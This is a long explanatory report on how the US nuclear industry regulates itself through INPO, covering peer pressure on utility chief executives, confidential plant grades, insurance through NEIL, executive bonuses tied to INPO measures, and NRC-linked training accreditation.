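Explaining a bad grade to 25 people who run the same kind of business is embarrassing, even if INPO did not intend the closed session to shame or punish anyone, as the commission wrote. It wrote that executives with low-rated plants typically described what they were doing about the causes. INPO evaluated each site every two years but held the session every year, so a bad grade presumably came up at two conferences in a row. At the second, the audience could ask whether executives had done what they promised the year before.

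### Why other chief executives are hard to ignore

Chief executives are used to criticism from regulators, journalists and campaigners, and can usually find a reason to discount it, such as that the inspector has never run a plant or the newspaper doesn't understand reactors. They can't easily say this about the heads of other nuclear utilities, whom they meet several times a year and will probably keep meeting for as long as they have their jobs.

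Not every chief executive is a nuclear expert. Place told Gallier that INPO and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run a four-week course on reactor technology for utility executives without a nuclear background. The grade carries weight because of who the evaluators are, and many of them run similar plants themselves. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015) lists technical staff who have done the work well as one reason that INPO succeeds. It also calls INPO's standards an "open book quiz". Utilities help to write the standards and know them in advance, so an executive with a bad grade can hardly claim that they were a surprise.

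The pressure also falls on the person who controls the money. A plant manager may know that the maintenance backlog is too long but be unable to hire anyone without head office approval. A chief executive who expects to answer for the plant in November has a reason to approve the request in March. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," Morris, the American Electric Power chairman, told Claims Journal. He said he was always clear about what was going on at the company's two Cook reactors, and less so about two of its coal-fired units.

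An executive who thinks a grade is unfair has few people to complain to, because INPO's board is made up largely of fellow utility executives. According to INPO's 2007 report, available from the NRC, 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities then sat on the board. INPO had 27 members, so about half probably had someone on the board. Ellis says the directors are critical of their peers and help deliver INPO's message, even to their own staff.

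The same arrangement could make everyone lenient. INPO grades each director's own plants, so directors may prefer an inspector who isn't too harsh. If 80 to 90 percent of grades are 1s or 2s, the plants could be good or the grading could be soft. INPO has some protection because its own chief executive usually comes from outside the industry. The directors also have a selfish reason to want dangerous plants found, since an accident at one would hurt them all.

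Executives who hear that another company is taking too much risk may offer to lend it some of their own staff. This helps because a struggling plant often lacks people who have seen the work done properly. It also puts the company under scrutiny, because the visitors can see whether it is doing what its chief executive promised, and they later return to their own employers. A chief executive who has just explained a rating of 4 to the whole industry would find it awkward to refuse.

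Few industries could arrange this so easily. Ellis points out that utilities mostly serve separate regions, use nearly identical technology and have few trade secrets to protect. A company that lends an engineer to a neighbouring utility therefore reveals very little commercially sensitive information.

The commission went further and said that the industry can use peer pressure to "clean out" poor management. Executives did lose their jobs over Peach Bottom, but that took a federal shutdown order as well as the disapproval of other utilities. Most of the evidence for peer pressure is testimony from executives who are proud of the system. Those executives were also dealing with the NRC and their insurer, so although the November meeting probably made some difference, it is hard to say how much any plant improved because its owner dreaded it.

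### What the secrecy buys

INPO shares each utility's grade beyond the utility itself but does not make it public. If only the utility saw its grade, the grade would be little more than advice. Publishing the grades would expose them to investors, politicians and opponents of nuclear power.

| Who | What they learned in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Chief executives in the closed session | Every site's grade |
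| Guests at the conference dinner | Which sites had a 1 |
| A site's own managers | Their site's results |
| NEIL, the utilities' insurer | The ratings, to help it set premiums |
| Investors, customers and the public | Nothing from INPO |

INPO forbids its members to distribute its evaluation reports outside their own organisations. In its chapter of the NRC report published in 2026, INPO defends this confidentiality by arguing that plant staff would otherwise speak less frankly. Members also may not use INPO's information to gain a competitive advantage, and INPO wants them to keep its documents out of lawsuits.

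Secrecy probably matters as much to the executives as to the plant staff. The head of a listed company might admit to 25 peers that he had put the wrong person in charge of a reactor, but he would probably not do so if shareholders, their lawyers and the state commission that sets his electricity prices could read what he said.

Confidentiality also makes INPO's own job easier. If ratings were public and a 4 could cut a company's share price by several percent, the company would fight the grade hard. Evaluators would start to worry about whether they could defend each finding in court, and a prudent INPO president might give a borderline plant a 3 instead. INPO would probably stop sharing hunches at exit meetings before it changed anything else.

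INPO may be becoming somewhat less secretive towards the government. Its chief executive, Robert Willard, said at a conference in March 2026 that INPO had not been very transparent with the NRC 13 years earlier but was now much more so, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). He was talking about INPO's view of the industry's performance and did not say that INPO hands over individual grades. But executives would presumably say less in the closed session if they believed their comments would reach the regulator.

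### Grades that investors never see

The obvious objection is that a secret grade wastes most of the pressure it could create. Investors can't sell their shares in a company because of a 4 they have never heard about. State commissions can't ask why customers are paying for a badly run plant, and people who live near it can't demand changes. (Many customers have no other electricity supplier to turn to, so the loss there is smaller.)

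The NRC's public assessments are only a partial substitute for INPO's confidential grades. Nearly all reactors are in the NRC's top category, so investors can learn very little from the assessments about whether a plant is good or mediocre. INPO's grades probably distinguish between plants much better, since far fewer sites had the top grade in 2011.

INPO's argument about frank conversations is a good reason to keep its reports secret, but a weaker reason to keep the grades secret, because a number from 1 to 5 does not reveal what any employee told the reviewers. INPO could publish the grades and keep everything else secret. A better reason to keep the grades secret is that companies would fight public ones, and INPO, which those companies fund, would find it hard to keep giving poor grades such as 4s.

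Good ratings can become public even though they are confidential. In June 2021 a senior vice president at Exelon's Nine Mile Point plant in New York State told staff that WANO had rated the plant "Exemplary", the highest grade, up from "Strong" in 2019. He added that every plant in Exelon's fleet now had the same rating. IBEW Local 97 (2021), a branch of the electrical workers' union, posted the message on its website.

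Companies don't want to announce a poor grade, such as a 4. In most markets, if well-run companies publicized their grades, investors would learn to suspect that a company that said nothing had something to hide. INPO's confidentiality rule makes that inference harder, because a company with a poor grade can say that it is only following the rule. The secrecy therefore most protects the companies that investors would most like to know about. That seems a drawback, though perhaps one worth accepting if the alternative is grades that nobody believes.

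### The conference under continuous monitoring

The main parts of the ritual still exist. INPO held its conference again in November 2025, and a photograph in Gallier's interview shows David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, on stage there with Place. INPO still grades its members' plants, and in its January 2025 account it lists "peer-to-peer accountability" among the things that make self-regulation work. INPO does not say there whether the president still reads every grade aloud, or whether a 4 still requires an explanation on the spot. Both seem likely, but the detailed description of the ritual is 15 years old.

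The grades must be much less surprising than they used to be. In 2014 INPO began using the Plant Performance Indicator, a statistical model that turns a station's current data into a number correlated with the INPO grade. INPO updates the indicator every quarter and shares it with the industry, according to the ninth national report, which the NRC published in 2022. Later versions use neural networks, which INPO says made the indicator more accurate and quicker to respond. Since 2018 INPO has monitored head offices as well as plants. Place told Gallier that utilities can use INPO's website to compare their performance with the entire industry's.

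Chief executives today probably have a good idea before the closed session of what the president will say about their own plants, and may have a fair idea of what he will say about everyone else's.

This makes the session less dramatic but could well make the pressure more useful. When a plant begins to slip, its managers may now hear from INPO within weeks, which gives the chief executive time to act before he faces his peers. However, frequent reports could become routine and end up with the chief executive's staff. INPO partly guards against this by still presenting the results of its site visits to the chief executive.

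INPO's target of having 90 percent of stations in its lightest category of engagement by 2030 may change the pressure on chief executives more than the monitoring does. The categories are not the same as the grades, but the two presumably rise and fall together. If nine stations in ten reach the top category, being there will no longer feel like a special honor. The few stations outside it will be more conspicuous, so the pressure will have to come more from the embarrassment of being among the worst. That should still frighten the chief executive of a failing plant, but one whose plant is merely decent would have less reason to improve it.

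### Fewer chief executives

The closed session in 2011 had 26 chief executives in it, and INPO now has only 22 members.

Mergers have probably helped in some ways. A weak performer is easier to notice in a smaller group. The owner of a large fleet loses more if another company has an accident, so it has a stronger reason to speak up. Within a fleet, the chief executive doesn't need to rely on peer pressure, since he can compare his own plants and replace the manager of the worst one. Exelon's plants all received the top rating in 2021, which suggests that this can work. Constellation took over the plants when it separated from Exelon in 2022.

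But the session depends on executives who are willing to criticise one another, and each merger leaves fewer of them. The head of a single-plant utility may hesitate to challenge a company that pays a large share of INPO's dues and lends it many of its experts. A rating of 4 is also easier to accept for an executive who has a dozen other plants rated 1 than for one whose only plant received the 4. And if the management of a very large fleet began to decline, many plants could get worse together, and there would be few other companies of comparable size to point it out.

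Mergers have probably strengthened the pressure on small operators and weakened it on the largest one, which seems to need it least at present. The drop from 26 to 22 is too small to matter much. A drop to five or six chief executives in a session would matter more, because they might find it easier to agree not to embarrass one another.

New companies may reverse the trend. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). More members would bring more critics, but they might not speak more candidly, because reactor developers compete for customers and investors and have designs to protect. Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them just so that they could talk.

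## How do ratings affect insurance premiums and executive pay?

NEIL, the utilities' own insurer, charges less to cover a highly rated site, so a bad rating can cost a utility money even if the public never hears about it. A utility's board can also tie managers' bonuses to the rating, or to the data behind it, so that managers personally lose money for poor results.

### A mutual insurer

NEIL is a mutual insurer, so a utility that buys a policy becomes a member and part-owner. It is a Bermuda company with offices in Wilmington, Delaware. The insurance rating agency AM Best (2025) affirmed NEIL's financial strength at A ("Excellent"), so members can reasonably expect it to pay their claims.

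NEIL covers a utility's own losses, whereas the Price-Anderson system compensates the public. The clean-up after the Three Mile Island accident cost about $1 billion, but the plant's owner had about $300 million of property insurance.

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.54(w), requires an operator to take reasonable steps to insure each site for at least $1.06 billion, or for whatever private insurers generally offer if that is less. The operator can instead show the NRC that it has equivalent protection. If stabilising and decontaminating the site would cost more than $100 million, the insurance money must go to that work first and then to replacing the operator's equipment.

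Operators report their insurance coverage to the NRC every year, and some have sent the policies themselves. In *Nuclear Insurance Protection*, Clark (2014) submitted three NEIL policies for the two-reactor South Texas Project, with limits totaling $2.75 billion, more than twice the federal minimum.

Outages can be expensive for NEIL too. San Onofre, a plant in Southern California, shut in January 2012 because of failed equipment and never restarted. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that NEIL settled the owners' outage claim for $400 million. Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd* (2023) puts NEIL's net premiums (what remains after it pays for its own reinsurance) at about $255 million, presumably for one year. On those figures, the San Onofre outage cost NEIL more than it now collects in net premiums from all its members in a year.

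If losses are too heavy, NEIL's board can make a retrospective call on every member for more money to cover accidents at any insured plant during the policy year, and members have to pay within 20 business days. Under its 2013 policies, the South Texas plant could have owed up to ten times its annual premium, or $32.5 million on the primary policy and $9.7 million on the second. In NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001), the limit for the same plant was five times a smaller premium, or $6.6 million. The plant's exposure to other utilities' accidents under the primary policy grew almost fivefold in 12 years.

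This gives each utility another reason to care how the others run their reactors. It is also slightly fairer than the flat charge under Price-Anderson, because a member's share of a call rises with its premium, including any surcharge for breaking NEIL's standards. A call is unlikely, though. Weiss Ratings puts NEIL's capital at $3.76 billion, and Exelon used to say in its annual reports that NEIL had never made a call.

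### How NEIL learns the ratings

In 1984 NEIL asked Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of insurance, to have INPO send NEIL each evaluation report. That December an INPO team found clear evidence of declining performance at the company's Peach Bottom plant, according to a letter from INPO's president that Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC. If INPO sent NEIL the team's report, NEIL could have read about the decline more than two years before the NRC ordered the plant shut.

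The arrangement was more restricted by 2011. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, NEIL could visit INPO's office at least once a year to look at the ratings, but INPO gave it no copies. INPO may have been worried about lawsuits, since a plaintiff could demand a report held in an insurer's files. NEIL probably lost little, because it can set a premium from a rating without keeping the findings behind it. INPO's more recent account also mentions access to the evaluation reports, so NEIL may now see more than it did in 2011.

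INPO promises its members confidentiality, so it can't give their grades to an insurer without their permission. The condition on Philadelphia Electric's insurance solved this problem, because a utility that needs insurance can hardly refuse permission. Once every member has given it, none of them looks singled out.

### What NEIL can do under its policies

NEIL also conducts its own inspections and has its own "loss control standards", some of which are mandatory. Its 2013 policy for South Texas allowed it to respond to problems at the plant in several ways.

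| Event | NEIL's response |
|---|---|
| INPO gives the plant a 5 | Charge an extra premium; the owner must report the grade within seven days |
| INPO suspends or cancels the owner's membership | The policy ends automatically if NEIL does not hear of it within five business days |
| The plant breaks a mandatory NEIL standard | Raise the premium or the deductible, or suspend the related cover |
| NEIL finds a dangerous condition | Ask the owner to fix it or take the equipment out of service, and suspend the related cover if the owner refuses |
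| The NRC orders a reactor shut | Suspend some or all of the cover at once |
| NEIL's board decides to end the policy | Cancel with 60 days' notice |

The ratings clause applies only to a grade of 5, which is rare. A plant that fell from a 1 to a 4 would not trigger it, although NEIL could charge more when the policy came up for renewal. Reporting a 5 is a condition of NEIL's duty to pay, so an owner that hid the grade and then had an accident might have no insurance.

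Under the membership clause, a utility that INPO suspended could keep its policy, at least for a while, by telling NEIL promptly. The oil spill commission wrote in 2011 that such a utility would also have to show NEIL how it would arrange oversight equivalent to INPO's. No utility had ever tried this. The commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling the cover of a member that dropped out, and the 60-day clause gives the board the power to cancel it.

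NEIL's mandatory standards probably affect a plant's daily work more directly than either clause. If an owner breaks a standard, a higher premium or deductible normally takes effect on the 31st day after NEIL notifies the owner. The owner can ask for a variance (permission to depart from the standard). NEIL then delays the increase while it considers the request, but backdates the increase if it refuses.

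An owner that disputes NEIL's decision can ask for a "senior peer review," in which a panel, usually five employees of other member utilities, hears both sides and gives a nonbinding written opinion. If the dispute continues, it goes to arbitration, and NEIL's other policyholders can read the arbitrators' decision with proprietary details removed. An owner that fights a surcharge may therefore have to justify its maintenance to people from other utilities, much as a chief executive whose plant INPO rates 4 has to explain himself at INPO's conference.

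### How much a better rating saves

The size of the discount for a good rating is not public. Wallace, the former Constellation Energy executive, listed an effect on "insurance premium and coverage" in his 2011 slides but gave no figure. NEIL sets its premiums from an unpublished internal manual.

The discount for a good rating cannot exceed the premium. For 2013, South Texas paid $3,254,500 for its first $500 million of property cover and $971,293 for the next layer, so even if a perfect rating had made both policies free, the owners would have saved only about $4.2 million.

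INPO estimates that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. The table compares this with possible surcharges on the $4.2 million, using percentages that are guesses.

| Surcharge for a poor rating | Cost per year | Years until it equals one shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.4 million | 24 |
| 25% | $1.1 million | 9 |
| 50% | $2.1 million | 5 |
| 100% | $4.2 million | Just over 2 |

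South Texas also had a third layer of property cover, and many plants buy outage cover, so the true figures would be somewhat higher, though they are unlikely to be many times higher. NEIL's net premiums of $255 million, spread evenly over about 95 reactors, come to $2.7 million each, compared with $2.1 million per reactor for the two South Texas policies. This is a rough check, because the total leaves out premiums that NEIL passes on to reinsurers and may include cover for other kinds of property.

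A utility that wants to save money has a much stronger reason to avoid shutdowns than to please its insurer, though the same maintenance may do both. The premium would matter more to a large fleet. But at the South Texas rate, a 25 percent surcharge on all of Constellation's roughly 21 reactors would still cost only about $11 million a year, about as much as one emergency shutdown.

Some utilities would pass the surcharge on to customers, because a utility can usually recover its insurance premiums where a state commission sets electricity prices according to its costs. Customers may also benefit when NEIL pays a claim. Insurance Journal reported that most of the San Onofre settlement would go to customers, and that a typical Edison household's bill would fall by 2 to 2.5 percent. A company that sells power in a competitive market keeps whatever it saves on premiums, so the discount should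 matter more to it.

Premiums also change for reasons unrelated to the plant. South Texas paid $1,323,600 for its first policy in 2001 and about two and a half times as much in 2013. The plant may have become riskier, or NEIL may have raised everyone's premiums to pay for losses elsewhere. A manager who sees only the bill can't easily tell how much of it reflects the plant's INPO rating.

### The threat of losing cover

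The oil spill commission concluded that utilities have a "tremendous financial incentive" to carry out INPO's recommendations. That seems far too strong if the commission meant the premium discount, but it is easier to defend if the commission meant the loss of insurance.

If a utility lost its NEIL cover over a dispute with INPO, it would have to find other insurance for a site worth billions of dollars or satisfy the NRC that it had equivalent protection. Its lenders would probably object too. One of the South Texas policies requires NEIL to pay certain property claims jointly to one of the plant's owners and to a bank acting as trustee, which suggests that creditors were relying on the cover.

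However, NEIL's board could not sensibly threaten to cancel the policy of every plant with a mediocre grade. Cancellation would remove money that a plant might need for a clean-up, and the resulting scandal could hurt the whole industry. The directors would also be acting against a company that partly owns NEIL. But if a plant is dangerous enough, they have a selfish reason to cancel its policy, since all the members could have to pay for its losses.

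The threat of cancellation therefore gives a utility a strong reason to stay in INPO and avoid open defiance, but almost no reason to work to raise its rating from a 2 to a 1. NEIL's power to suspend cover when the NRC shuts a reactor also adds little incentive to improve, because the plant already faces a federal order by then.

The threat of losing cover probably influences companies more than the premium discount does, even though NEIL has apparently never had to cancel a policy because a member left INPO. The discount may still be useful inside a company, because it gives the finance department a reason to ask about the INPO rating, and a nuclear executive who wants a bigger maintenance budget can point to the possible saving.

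### Bonuses tied to INPO measures

A bonus can reward improvements that are too small for NEIL or the NRC to care about. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plant manager has a target bonus of $100,000, a fifth of which depends on the INPO rating. He would lose $20,000 if the plant got a 2 instead of a 1. He may care about this more than about a $1 million premium increase that somebody else pays.

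Publicly traded companies have to explain their top executives' pay in a proxy statement, the document they send shareholders before the annual meeting. But nobody seems to have published a tally of which utilities tie bonuses to INPO measures or how much money depends on them. In the 2010s, PG&E, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, tied bonuses to a composite of performance indicators that plants report to INPO, such as radiation exposure and the share of time a reactor was able to produce power.

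PG&E's measure was built from operating data and differs from the grade INPO gives after an evaluation. INPO's confidentiality rule makes that grade awkward to use for setting executive pay. If a company announced that its executives would get a bonus for a rating of 1, and later reported paying none, investors would know that the plant had missed a 1.

The problem is worst for a company with a single nuclear plant. Talen Energy's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 2.2 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, all at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Any payment for an INPO grade would reveal something about that plant, whereas Constellation could report an average for its fleet.

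Talen is also mainly a fossil-fuel company. Nuclear power makes up about a sixth of its 13.1 gigawatts of capacity, so its board has good reasons to base most of the chief executive's bonus on other things. A measure of nuclear performance would make more sense for the executive in charge of Susquehanna than for the chief executive.

A company can instead reward a high capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant produces. Shareholders can understand this figure, and publishing it does not break any promise to INPO. A badly maintained plant tends to break down, so the measure rewards some of the same work as INPO's ratings do. But it gives managers a reason to keep a reactor running when they should shut it down for repairs.

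Proxy statements probably miss some pay tied to INPO ratings, so the practice could be fairly common even if few companies disclose it. The statements cover only a handful of senior executives, so a plant manager's bonus plan would not appear in one. A board can also consider the rating when it judges an executive's general performance, without setting a formula.

### When a bonus discourages candour

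INPO depends on people telling its evaluators about problems. Managers whose pay falls with their plant's grade have a reason to hide problems, rehearse their staff before the visit, and dispute the findings. Evaluators may also hesitate to give a low grade. Some are peers who know that a rating of 3 could reduce a colleague's pay, and who may expect people from that colleague's plant to evaluate their own plant next year.

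A bonus can do damage even when everyone reports honestly. *Changing Business as Usual* describes the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, or the avoidance of ordinary workplace injuries, when they should have paid more attention to the hazards that cause explosions. BP later reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. That figure may well have been accurate, but it did not measure the risk of an explosion.

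An INPO grade is harder to manipulate than an injury rate. The evaluators look at the whole plant, watch the work themselves and interview many people, so a manager would find it hard to hide a serious problem from them. If they discovered that he had tried, the grade would presumably suffer. A bonus based on data that the plant itself reports is easier to manipulate, since managers can often improve a number by changing how they classify events.

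Companies can also limit the damage by making the INPO measure a small part of the bonus, or by averaging the measure over several years so that one bad visit reduces the bonus less. They can reward people for raising problems, too. Shell's American president told the oil spill commission that the company gave awards to workers who called for a job to stop because they thought something was wrong. Such an award may convince other workers more than a speech about openness would, because it goes to someone who has just cost the company money.

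Such awards may not be enough where people are already afraid to report problems. In a survey a few weeks before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, 46 percent of the crew members surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A manager with a bonus at stake would have one more reason to discourage those reports.

A modest bonus for a good INPO grade seems worth the risk if outsiders visit often enough to check what they are told. A bonus tied to data the plant itself reports is harder to justify, especially at the strongest plants, which now get fewer full-sized visits.

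## How does training accreditation work as a sanction?

A utility can get a poor INPO rating without breaking any law, but if one of its training programmes loses accreditation, it may have to convince the NRC that it still complies with a federal rule. Place told Gallier that accreditation is the only INPO activity directly tied to NRC regulation. Creating that tie took ten years and a lawsuit in which the industry was on the losing side.

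### From the 1982 statute to the training rule

Before the Three Mile Island accident, Forrest Remick, a nuclear engineer who later served on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found that many operators learned by rote from indifferent instructors. According to an NRC history, he also doubted that federal examinations covered what mattered most for running a plant safely. After the accident, the Kemeny Commission concluded that poor training contributed significantly to the risks of nuclear plants.

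Congress addressed training in section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a short provision proposed by Senator Lowell Weicker of Connecticut. The bill's managers added it on the last day of the session, too late for a committee to examine it. It gave the NRC 12 months from 7 January 1983 to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" establishing "instructional requirements" for plant staff. NRC staff proposed a rule in February 1984, a month after the deadline, according to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*.

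In March 1985 the NRC's commissioners issued a policy statement that listed five essential elements of good training and encouraged utilities to have their programmes accredited through INPO. The statement required neither the elements nor accreditation, and the NRC said it would delay new rules for at least two years to see how the industry did.

The NRC calls these five elements together a systems approach to training. The utility analyses a job, works out what someone has to learn to do it, and builds a course to teach that. It then tests the trainees and revises the course according to how they perform at work. For example, if mechanics keep reassembling a valve wrongly, the utility should change their course.

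Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, petitioned the NRC for binding rules in 1986 and sued while the petition was pending. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1988 because it came too late to challenge the 1985 policy and too early to challenge the NRC's refusal of the petition. Later that year, the NRC decided that accreditation was working and reissued its policy with small changes. According to an NRC paper, one change ended the discretion the policy had allowed in inspecting and enforcing training. Because the statement was new, Public Citizen could also challenge it in time.

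Public Citizen won its case against the NRC on 17 April 1990. The NRC had argued that "guidance" could mean advice. Wald (1990), in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted that "guidance" was ambiguous but found that "requirements" was not. Congress had used similar wording about firefighting equipment in coal mines, for example, and everyone understood that the equipment was mandatory.

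The NRC also said that its policy amounted to a requirement in practice, because it would act against any plant with deficient training. But its lawyer conceded that the NRC could not punish a utility merely for ignoring the policy and would have to show that the plant was unsafe under some other rule. Wald wrote that many utilities might comply voluntarily, but that to call this a requirement was "to mock the word".

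The Nuclear Utility Management and Resources Council, an industry group, joined the case on the NRC's side. Both argued that binding rules would make plants less safe because utilities would stop trying to exceed the legal minimum. Wald said they should make that argument to Congress.

The NRC asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court refused in June 1990. Judge Stephen Williams, writing for himself and three colleagues, complained that the original decision had in effect deleted the statute's words about guidance. But he thought the NRC could probably write regulations that kept most of the flexibility it wanted.

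The NRC issued its training rule, 10 CFR 50.120, in April 1993. It requires a systems approach to training for nine categories of plant workers, including shift supervisors, mechanics and chemistry technicians. A separate rule, 10 CFR Part 55, covers the operators who need a federal licence. The NRC accepts that an accredited programme satisfies the training rule, although the rule does not require accreditation.

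The lawsuit therefore helped INPO, though Public Citizen did not intend that. A utility that lost accreditation for its mechanics' training used to lose only a mark of quality, because the NRC's policy was just advice. Since 1993 it would also lose its usual way of showing that it obeys the law.

### Getting and keeping accreditation

A station seeks accreditation separately for each type of job. INPO listed 12 types in 2007, from reactor operators to radiation protection technicians. INPO manages the process, but the National Nuclear Accrediting Board makes the decisions.

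The station first evaluates its own programmes, with help from INPO staff. A team of INPO and industry people then visits and compares the training with written objectives. INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2003 that it had raised the experience required of the visiting peers and added a senior adviser, usually an industry training manager, to each team (NRC meeting summary, 2003). Finally, the programmes go before the Accrediting Board.

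The Board has a pool of 16 to 24 people from the nuclear industry, universities and training departments in other industries, including some NRC nominees. Five sit at each hearing, and at least three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. These outside members could outvote any utility members who wanted to go easy on a fellow utility, a protection that INPO's own board lacks.

Outsiders have a majority of the votes on the Accrediting Board, but they depend on insiders for much of what they know about a station. INPO convenes the Board and provides its staff support, and the visiting team that reports on the station comes from INPO and the industry. Board members from outside the utilities may also have close ties to the nuclear business.

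The Board can reach four kinds of decision.

| Decision | Effect on the programme | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Award or renew | Accredited, with the next renewal in six years | Accepts that it meets the training rule |
| Defer | A new programme must fix its problems before it gets accreditation | Cannot yet rely on accreditation |
| Probation | Must improve to keep its accreditation | Reviews the reasons and checks that the plant is safe and complies with the rules |
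| Withdraw | Loses accreditation | Assesses the utility's account of the reasons, and may inspect or issue orders |

In 2007 accreditation was renewed every four years. The cycle is now six years, which means a third fewer renewal decisions. INPO still looks at training during its regular evaluations, and the Board can put a programme on probation if it has concerns. But if a programme declines soon after renewal, it could now be about two years longer before the station has to defend it at a scheduled hearing.

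### Probation in 2006 and 2012

In 2006 the Board considered 160 programmes at 27 stations and renewed 148 of them. It put the other 12, at two stations, on probation for six months. INPO reported that both stations took considerable corrective action and spent money on their training. They then presented the improvements to the Board, which renewed the accreditation of all 12 programmes.

The stations had presented about six programmes each on average, and the two with programmes on probation had 12 on probation between them. The Board may therefore have put every programme those two presented on probation. If so, the problem was probably the stations' overall management of training, since six separate programmes are unlikely to go wrong at once by coincidence.

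There were two more cases in 2012. INPO carried out 33 team visits that year, and boards reviewed 227 programmes at 38 hearings. Seven programmes at two facilities ended up on probation, according to meeting notes by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That was 3 percent of the programmes reviewed, compared with 7.5 percent in 2006, though two years are too few to show a trend. (The notes attribute the probations to INPO, although formally the decision is the Board's. Even NRC staff apparently don't always bother with the distinction.)

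The public accounts of these four cases don't name the stations or explain what was wrong with their training. INPO treats the details of each plant's accreditation as private, as it does evaluation reports, though it encourages stations to let the NRC see the results. Utilities are more willing to discuss successes. For example, Entergy announced in *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation* that the Board's 2019 votes to renew accreditation at the company's stations were unanimous.

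In 2006, the Board gave probation to about one in 13 of the stations it considered, whereas INPO had never suspended a member as of 2007. A training manager preparing for a hearing therefore has good reason to think that failure is possible.

### What probation and withdrawal cost a utility

A programme on probation may still comply with federal law, because the Board's standard is higher than the legal minimum. The NRC still looks into the reasons for the probation. Probation also allows INPO to begin its procedure for escalating pressure on a member. The utility must find the money and people to fix its training by a deadline, which was six months away in the 2006 cases.

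Withdrawal of accreditation involves the NRC more directly. The utility must report the circumstances, and the NRC decides how serious they are. If the training process has broken down or there is a significant safety problem, the NRC says it will inspect immediately. It can then send a confirmatory action letter, which records what the utility has agreed to do, or issue a binding order.

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Inspection Manual*, these inspections continue until the utility regains its accreditation, and the NRC reconsiders their scope and frequency at least once a year. A utility that loses accreditation therefore faces repeated visits from a regulator that can fine it, instead of a review by its peers every six years.

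Losing accreditation could also make it harder for a utility to get new operators licensed. A licence application normally has to describe the applicant's training and experience, but the utility can leave this out if it certifies that the applicant has completed an NRC-approved programme that uses a systems approach to training and a suitable simulator. Without accreditation, the utility would lack the usual evidence that its programme qualifies, and might have to document each applicant's training separately.

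Existing operators need regular retraining, which at a typical plant includes 40 or more hours a year in a simulator. The utility can design this retraining by the systems approach or follow a list of contents in the federal rules. If it could no longer show that it used the systems approach, it would have to follow the list.

None of this cancels an operator's licence or closes a reactor, but a long interruption in licensing would eventually make it difficult to staff the control room. The NRC requires a minimum number of licensed operators on site, and a utility could not quickly replace people who left, because an initial training class typically includes at least 200 hours in the simulator. The danger is probably remote, since the NRC could find other evidence that the operators were competent, but plant managers would still want to avoid it.

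The threat of withdrawing accreditation probably has most of its effect while a programme is still on probation, when the utility has time to avoid the inspections and paperwork. The two stations in 2006 evidently thought it worth paying to do so. However, accreditation covers much less than an INPO rating. A station could have excellent courses and still put off repairs to its pumps, and the Accrediting Board would have little reason to object unless the neglect was related to training.

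### What the NRC and the utilities get from the arrangement

The NRC's use of accreditation is an example of regulator reliance, in which a regulator accepts a private body's judgement in place of its own inspection. Recognising accreditation saves the NRC work, and the NRC says it also encourages the industry to improve training on its own initiative. Proposals to license private auditors of AI developers also depend on regulator reliance.

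Utilities avoid having two organisations examine the same courses in full, and INPO gets a sanction with legal consequences.

Accreditation may also give INPO some influence over new reactor companies, several of which have been slow to join. Place said that any newcomer licensed under 10 CFR Part 50 or Part 52, the NRC's two established licensing rules, will have to meet the training rule. INPO is adapting accreditation for these companies. Camacho reported that many reactor developers want to own their plants themselves and are looking to INPO for help with training operators. A start-up that doubts the value of INPO's other work might still want accreditation.

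The NRC and INPO set the terms in a memorandum of agreement and have rewritten it several times. The version in force at their 2023 meeting on training dates from 1 December 2022, according to Miller's *Coordination Meeting on Training–Related Issues*. An appendix covers training. NRC staff observe Accrediting Board sessions and some of INPO's work at stations. The two bodies also hold an annual coordination meeting that the public can observe. The June 2025 meeting was scheduled for two hours, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule*.

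Law Insider's *INPO Activities Sample Clauses*, a collection of contract clauses, reproduces terms that appear to come from a version of the agreement. Under these terms, INPO agrees to consider the NRC's recommendations on its training programmes and criteria. It must also give the NRC each new edition of the accreditation objectives and criteria and make it public. Outsiders can therefore read the standard, but they can't find out how a particular station measured up to it.

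In return, the NRC promises not to "codify" INPO's documents, meaning it will not issue regulatory documents that duplicate them. If a station loses accreditation, inspectors have to base their plan on the station's own training documents instead of copying INPO's. This prevents INPO's standard of excellence from becoming a legal minimum. If every improvement that utilities wrote into INPO's criteria became law, they would have a good reason to write easier criteria. The promise partly addresses the concern that the industry raised in court in 1990.

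### Has the NRC handed over a public duty?

Utilities pay for INPO, help write the accreditation criteria and supply people for the visiting teams, and the NRC accepts the resulting accreditation as evidence that the utilities are obeying the law. Scott Morris, an industry consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that for operations and maintenance training the NRC "has delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak, to INPO". Morris meant this as praise and called the two organisations complementary, but others could make the same point as a criticism.

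In the 1990 decision, Wald held that the NRC had to set binding requirements, but she did not have to decide whether the NRC could then rely on an accrediting board's judgment that a utility met them. The 1993 rule set those requirements, which left Public Citizen's legal objection much weaker. It is still unclear whether the NRC would notice if the Board became too lenient.

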